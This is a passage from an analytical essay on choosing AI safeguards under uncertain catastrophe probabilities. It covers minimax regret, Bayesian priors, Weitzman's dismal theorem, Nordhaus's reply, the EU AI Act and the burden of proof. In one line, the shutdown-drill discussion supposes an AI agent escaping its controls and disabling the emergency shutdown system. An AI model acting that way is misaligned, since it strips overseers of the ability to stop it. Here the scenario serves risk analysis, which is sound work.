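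The main objection is that regret depends on which options are considered. Suppose a strong safeguard costs $280 million a year and removes 90% of the risk, while a weak one costs $100 million and removes 50%. With only these options, the largest regret is about $180 million for the strong safeguard and $220 million for the weak one, so the strong one is chosen. Adding the option of doing nothing raises the strong safeguard's largest regret to $279 million and leaves the weak one's at $220 million. The weak safeguard is now chosen, even though nobody would choose the added option, which has a largest regret of $620 million.

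The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's costs at the two bounds. It favors the safeguard once the pessimistic bound gets more than about 5.5% of the weight. A decision maker can use the weight to state how cautious they want to be, and a weight of 100% is the same as maximin. But the weight is arbitrary. Two companies with identical evidence could choose 3% and 30% and reach opposite decisions, and no further data would show which was right. An analyst can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the 5.5% threshold and letting readers judge whether their own weight would be higher.

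Taking the middle of the range doesn't avoid the choice either, because the middle can be calculated in two ways. The arithmetic midpoint, 0.5%, is nine times the break-even probability, while the geometric midpoint, 0.032%, is below it. With only two options and expected losses that rise in proportion to the probability, minimax regret always leads to the same decision as the arithmetic midpoint. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, that midpoint is roughly half the pessimistic bound, and the optimistic bound hardly affects it.

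### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians would say that none of these rules is necessary, and that the decision maker should instead describe their beliefs as a probability distribution over the range and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. In this example, only the average of the distribution affects the choice.

Suppose someone thinks the probability is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between 0.001% and 1%. Their median is the geometric midpoint, 0.032%, but their average is 0.14%, because the higher probabilities pull it up. They should therefore buy the safeguard, but they would turn it down if they used the geometric midpoint as their estimate. A Bayesian who rejects the safeguard must give much more weight to the low end, for example 97% to a probability of 0.001% and 3% to a probability of 1%.

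Averaging uses everything the person believes, and adding an irrelevant option can't reverse the choice. Manski finds averaging compelling when the person has a credible distribution, but he thinks people often lack one. Bayesians may then suggest a default prior, but the choice of default affects the decision. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must have a single probability.

That disagreement makes little difference for the $50 million safeguard, because minimax regret and most plausible distributions lead to the same choice. It would matter if the safeguard cost $300 million, which would raise the break-even probability to 0.33%. The person with an average of 0.14% would then reject it, while someone using minimax regret would still accept it.

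Manski's own proposal, "adaptive diversification", avoids an all-or-nothing choice. During the pandemic, he suggested that some places suppress the virus while others only slow it, and that governments shift towards whichever policy worked better. If the cost and protection of the $300 million safeguard both rise in proportion to coverage, covering two-thirds of a company's systems would cut the largest regret from $299 million to about $200 million.

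That condition may not hold for a catastrophe, since a single unprotected system could cause one. Learning would also be much slower than in a pandemic. Comparing protected and unprotected systems would soon show a difference in ordinary failures, but with a yearly probability of at most 1%, it would seldom include a catastrophe.

### When the size of the loss is uncertain

If losses vary in size, the break-even formula needs the average loss per event. For a tail-dominated harm, that average can be even less certain than the probability. This uncertainty matters a lot in the example of disasters that kill more than 100 people. Suppose each death counts as a $10 million loss, no disaster can kill more than 8 billion people, and the safeguard again costs $50 million and removes 90% of the risk.

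| Shape parameter | Average deaths per disaster | Average loss | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | $3 billion | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1,900 | $19 billion | 0.29% |
| 1.5 | 98,500 | $985 billion | 0.0056% |

With a shape parameter of 0.5, the safeguard is not worth buying at any yearly probability of such a disaster between 0.001% and 1%. With the other two values, it is worth buying at 1% but not at 0.001%. Across these probabilities and shape parameters, the expected loss ranges from $30,000 to almost $10 billion a year, so a better estimate of the probability alone might not settle the decision.

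The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works equally well against disasters of every size. Suppose instead that it stops every disaster with fewer than a million deaths and none of the larger ones. At a shape parameter of 1.5, it would stop about 599 disasters in 600 but prevent only 3% of the expected deaths. A safeguard's success rate against ordinary incidents can therefore greatly overstate the share of expected deaths it would prevent.

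The maximum loss can also matter a great deal. With a shape parameter of 1.5, raising the maximum tenfold roughly halves the break-even probability. Without a maximum, the average loss is infinite when the shape parameter is 1 or above, so the break-even probability is zero.

A company may also have a much lower maximum loss than society does. If it would go bankrupt after losing $20 billion, it has no financial reason to count the other $80 billion of a $100 billion loss. Its break-even probability for the original safeguard is therefore 0.28%, five times society's. If the probability of the loss is between those two break-even points, the safeguard is worth buying for society but not for the company.

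### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected costs can be infinite even when total losses are limited. This result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns what people would give up to protect themselves from a collapse in living standards.

Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. In a standard economic model, an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η) times as much as an extra unit today, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen by 99%.

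Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known spread. Large falls in C then become rarer faster than the value of an extra unit rises, so the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But in practice people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has much fatter tails. With ten observations, the chance of a fall of at least five standard deviations rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 3,700. The value of an extra unit now rises faster than the probability falls, so its expected value is infinite, and it stays infinite for any finite number of observations.

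Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything to guarantee their descendants a little more. Weitzman removes the infinity by placing a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments place a value on saving a life. The results depend heavily on that value, which he presumes is very large.

His example was climate change. He assumed a 5% probability that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% probability of more than 20°C of warming. He based these figures on 22 studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He called them "wildly uncertain", but argued that more uncertainty about such probabilities makes them harder to ignore.

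William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's model of risk aversion, they should pay however unlikely the impact is, even if the probability has a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

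Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail is not enough by itself. If the probability density of consumption close to zero is proportional to C^k, expected welfare is finite whenever

k + 2 − η > 0.

It is finite with η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, for example, but not with η = 3.5 and k = 1. Weitzman's result is more extreme because he gives the logarithm of consumption a fat tail, which Nordhaus considers an additional assumption.

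Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, their danger would be irrelevant to the choice between policies. Likewise, if a safeguard fails against the largest disasters, their danger is irrelevant to whether to adopt it.

Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, but his remedy is close to Weitzman's, since both give the worst case a finite value. The practical question is how much the decision changes as the analyst includes more extreme events. Nordhaus suggests a test using building codes. A planner works out how far houses should be from a fault line to withstand a once-in-100-years earthquake, then repeats the calculation for earthquakes that are ten and a hundred times rarer. If the distance levels off, the planner can stop. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the most extreme events determine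 the answer.

Nordhaus concluded that climate change had not been shown to be a case of the second kind, partly because ancient climate records limit how sensitive temperatures can be, and partly because the distribution of past economic collapses doesn't have a fat enough tail. No comparable records exist for AI. An analyst can still run the test by raising the maximum loss and checking whether the decision changes. If it keeps changing, the analyst should justify the maximum as carefully as the probability.

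### What is further evidence worth?

More evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. With bounds of 0.001% and 1%, a study that halved the pessimistic bound to 0.5% would leave the break-even point inside the range, and minimax regret would still favour the safeguard. A study that lowered that bound below 0.056% would save the company $50 million a year.

A Bayesian who considers every order of magnitude in the range equally likely would buy the safeguard, but would also believe there is a 58% chance that the true probability is below break-even. Learning the exact probability would save them $22 million a year on average, because they could cancel the safeguard if it wasn't worth the cost. A study would therefore be worth at most that much to them, and less if it only narrowed the range.

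Waiting for a longer record would be useless because, by the rule of three, it would take about 5,400 years without a catastrophe to exclude a yearly probability above 0.056%.

Breaking the probability into steps works better. Suppose AI agents commit ten serious breaches a year, as in the earlier example, but each breach now has a chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 of becoming a catastrophe. This gives the range of 0.001% to 1% a year. Counting the breaches more carefully would barely move either bound, so the company should study what happens after a breach.

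Now suppose the company has an emergency shutdown system that the estimate left out. If the system fails at most 5% of the time, the pessimistic bound falls from 1% to 0.05%, just below break-even. By the rule of three, 60 independent drills without a failure would support that 5% limit with 95% confidence. But the limit has to hold in breaches that would otherwise become catastrophes, so the drills would have to resemble those breaches. An agent that could escape its other controls might also be able to disable the shutdown system.

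Delay also has a cost. If the company goes without the safeguard for a year while it runs the drills, it saves $49.1 million if the true probability is 0.001%, but takes on an extra $850 million in expected losses if the probability is 1%. If the company can cancel the safeguard later, buying it before running the drills would usually be better. The case for testing first would be stronger if the safeguard required $500 million upfront that the company couldn't recover. Postponing a product as a precaution also means losing whatever good it would have done.

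### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but it doesn't specify how to calculate either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method in the European Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

A range leaves room for both optimistic and pessimistic readings. For example, if the confidence interval for the yearly probability that a chatbot causes self-harm runs from 0.001% to 1%, a cautious assessor could use the upper limit. An assessor who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation could use the lower limit, which is a thousand times smaller.

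The freedom matters because companies assess many of their own systems. The Act treats AI systems in certain sensitive areas as high-risk, but a company can avoid that label by judging that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. A company could claim that a harm it has never observed has a probability of zero, so it would benefit from collecting little data. They attribute this reading to frequentists, which is unfair to most frequentists, because their rule of three gives a higher limit on the probability when there is less data. As a remedy, they suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations.

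The Act is also vague about how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them gives the expected loss, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that an extreme harm with a very low probability could then count as a minimal risk. They argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how bad a harm would be before they consider how likely it is. Their evidence includes the near-total ban on police using live facial recognition in public places, which applies however likely the harm is.

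A severity-first approach would keep catastrophic harms in an assessment even if someone gave them a low probability. It wouldn't settle what to do about them, because nearly any imagined catastrophe is severe enough to pass the first stage, and people would still disagree about its probability at the second.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can show they meet by following a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the part on safety.

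The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may use numbers, words or a mixture. The chapter's examples include a range such as "X-Y%" and a single word such as "moderate", so a developer could comply without giving any bounds.

The code is stricter about the decision itself. Developers must set criteria for an acceptable risk, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed only if the risk meets the criteria. The margin must account for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. This pushes developers towards the pessimistic end of a range, but they choose the criteria and the size of the margin themselves.

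Developers must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. A developer could meet the second requirement with a break-even figure, such as "the risk is no longer acceptable if the shutdown system fails more than 5% of the time". An outsider could check that statement much more easily than a rating of "moderate".

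### Who should have to prove what?

When a threshold falls between the bounds, the burden of proof determines which bound to use. If a developer has to show that its system is safe enough, regulators will act on the pessimistic bound until the developer lowers it. If regulators have to show that the system is too dangerous, the developer can act on the optimistic bound until regulators raise it.

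Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification on those who want restrictions. Weitzman says analysts who leave out the extreme tail should explain why it doesn't matter. Nordhaus thinks the assumptions of Weitzman's dismal theorem are too strong to support such a broad claim. The European code requires developers to justify the risk before they proceed, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully.

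The cost of the precaution should affect the decision. Going without the $50 million safeguard is a larger possible mistake than buying it, so it seems reasonable to ask its opponents for proof. If the safeguard cost $500 million, the largest regret would be $499 million with it and $400 million without it, so the burden of proof would shift to its supporters. At $5 billion, the break-even probability would be 5.6%, above the pessimistic bound, so the safeguard wouldn't be worth buying at any probability in the range.

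There is a strong argument for placing the burden on developers, at least for the parts of an estimate that they can measure, because only the developer can run the shutdown drills or inspect all of its logs. If regulators carry the burden, the developer may be better off not looking for evidence, as Gasiola and colleagues fear. A developer that carries the burden has a good reason to run the drills, since 60 successful ones could save it $50 million a year.

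No developer can prove that a catastrophe is impossible. A regulator that places the burden of proof on developers therefore has to say in advance which assumptions it will accept and what evidence would be enough. Otherwise developers would have no way to meet that burden and little reason to run the drills.
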